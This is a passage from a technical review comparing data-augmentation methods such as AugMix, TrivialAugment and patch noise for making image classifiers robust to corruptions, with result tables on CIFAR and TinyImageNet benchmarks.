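The stylised ANT3x3 network beats AugMix by 4.3 points on the full benchmark, and essentially all of that lead comes from noise. On the other corruptions, the two tie on average but have different strengths. AugMix is 12 points better on zoom blur and eight on motion blur, while the stylised network is eight points better on snow, frost and fog. AugMix is also 3.4 points more accurate on clean images, which would make it the better choice for most users whose pictures aren't noisy. Its scores may be partly due to overlap between its edits and the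 test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of those edits, posterising (reducing the number of colour levels), looks much like JPEG damage.

### Noise on top of other augmentations

AugMix is weak on noise, so adding noise to it seems an obvious step. Siedel and colleagues added their three-norm mixture to AugMix and to TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen simple operation, such as a rotation, to each image. The noise column is again calculated from their scores.

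| DenseNet | Clean error (%) | 4 noises, error (%) | 15 others, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 23.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix + noise | 25.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment | 20.0 | 55.1 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment + noise | 22.4 | 27.5 | 37.4 |
| TinyImageNet, AugMix | 36.8 | 69.3 | 66.4 |
| TinyImageNet, AugMix + noise | 38.1 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| TinyImageNet, TrivialAugment | 34.5 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
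| TinyImageNet, TrivialAugment + noise | 34.4 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

On CIFAR-100, adding noise to AugMix improves robustness to noise but almost nothing else. Adding it to TrivialAugment makes the network four points worse on the other corruptions, although the average over all 19 still improves because the gain on noise is so large. On TinyImageNet, adding noise helps a little with everything except clean images.

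Patch noise gave a similarly modest benefit on ImageNet. Lopes and colleagues added it to AutoAugment, a learned selection of simple operations, after removing the contrast and colour operations that overlap with the benchmark. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 67.4% to 65.6%, or from 69.7% to 68.2% when the noise corruptions are left out of the average. Clean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.3%.

Noise can also be combined with adversarial training. When Kireev and colleagues added their layerwise method, RLAT, to ANT3x3 on ImageNet-100, corruption accuracy rose from 57.7% to 58.3%, and they describe the gains as cumulative. The 0.6-point increase is about half the 1.3 points that RLAT alone added to the standard network, and it could be partly chance.

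### Recent results

The ImageNet-C scores above date from 2019 to 2021 and have since been surpassed. On smaller images, the leading methods still used noise at the end of 2025. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 97.0% on clean images. It lists NoisyMix, at 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C, as the previous leader on the public ranking RobustBench. NoisyMix also uses noise, together with AugMix, blending of different training images, and a loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on several altered copies of an image.

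The 2025 pipeline replaces some training photographs with generated images, stylises a share of the images and applies TrivialAugment. For the CIFAR-10 record it also erases random rectangles and adds $p$-norm noise inside random patches, combining the two changes to the noise described above. The group says it left out noise types that occur in the test sets, which is doubtful because its list includes $p=2$, which is practically Gaussian noise.

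Comparing their networks with and without noise gives an estimate of how much the noise contributes. Both networks in the first row use random erasing, but in the last two rows only the network with noise uses it. Each score is the best of three runs.

| Recipe before adding noise | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) | TinyImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | 72.9 → 85.0 | 48.8 → 62.4 | 26.4 → 27.5 |
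| TrivialAugment | 87.1 → 91.7 | 65.0 → 71.2 | 39.6 → 40.3 |
| Synthetic and stylised images, TrivialAugment | 91.4 → 92.4 | 71.1 → 72.9 | 49.3 → 48.4 |

Adding noise helps less as the rest of the training recipe improves. On CIFAR-10-C, it adds 12 points to a weak recipe and about one to the strongest. On TinyImageNet-C, it adds little to a weak recipe and seems to hurt the strongest, and the group's best network used no noise. The paper doesn't report results on noise corruptions separately from the others, so the remaining gains on CIFAR-10-C may come mostly from noise corruptions.

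Confining noise to patches seems to protect clean accuracy. In the earlier work, whole-image noise lowered the TrivialAugment DenseNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images by 2.4 points. In 2025, patch noise and erasing left the clean accuracy of a different network almost unchanged, at 81.8%. Adding noise also takes little computation, whereas stylisation made each epoch take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary training.

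A loss that encourages similar outputs did not help this pipeline in the same way. It raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C, even though it required three times as many images per step.

Siedel and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, that was pretrained on ImageNet. Without any of these augmentations, it scored 54.6% on TinyImageNet-C, compared with 24.6% for their usual network trained from scratch. Adding TrivialAugment, erasing and noise raised the transformer's score to 57.7%, while adding synthetic stylised images and TrivialAugment, without noise, raised it to 62.0%. The transformer's 30-point advantage over the usual network is partly specific to this test, because TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs and the transformer had already seen its categories. Even so,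 that advantage was about ten times the gain from adding TrivialAugment, erasing and noise to the transformer.
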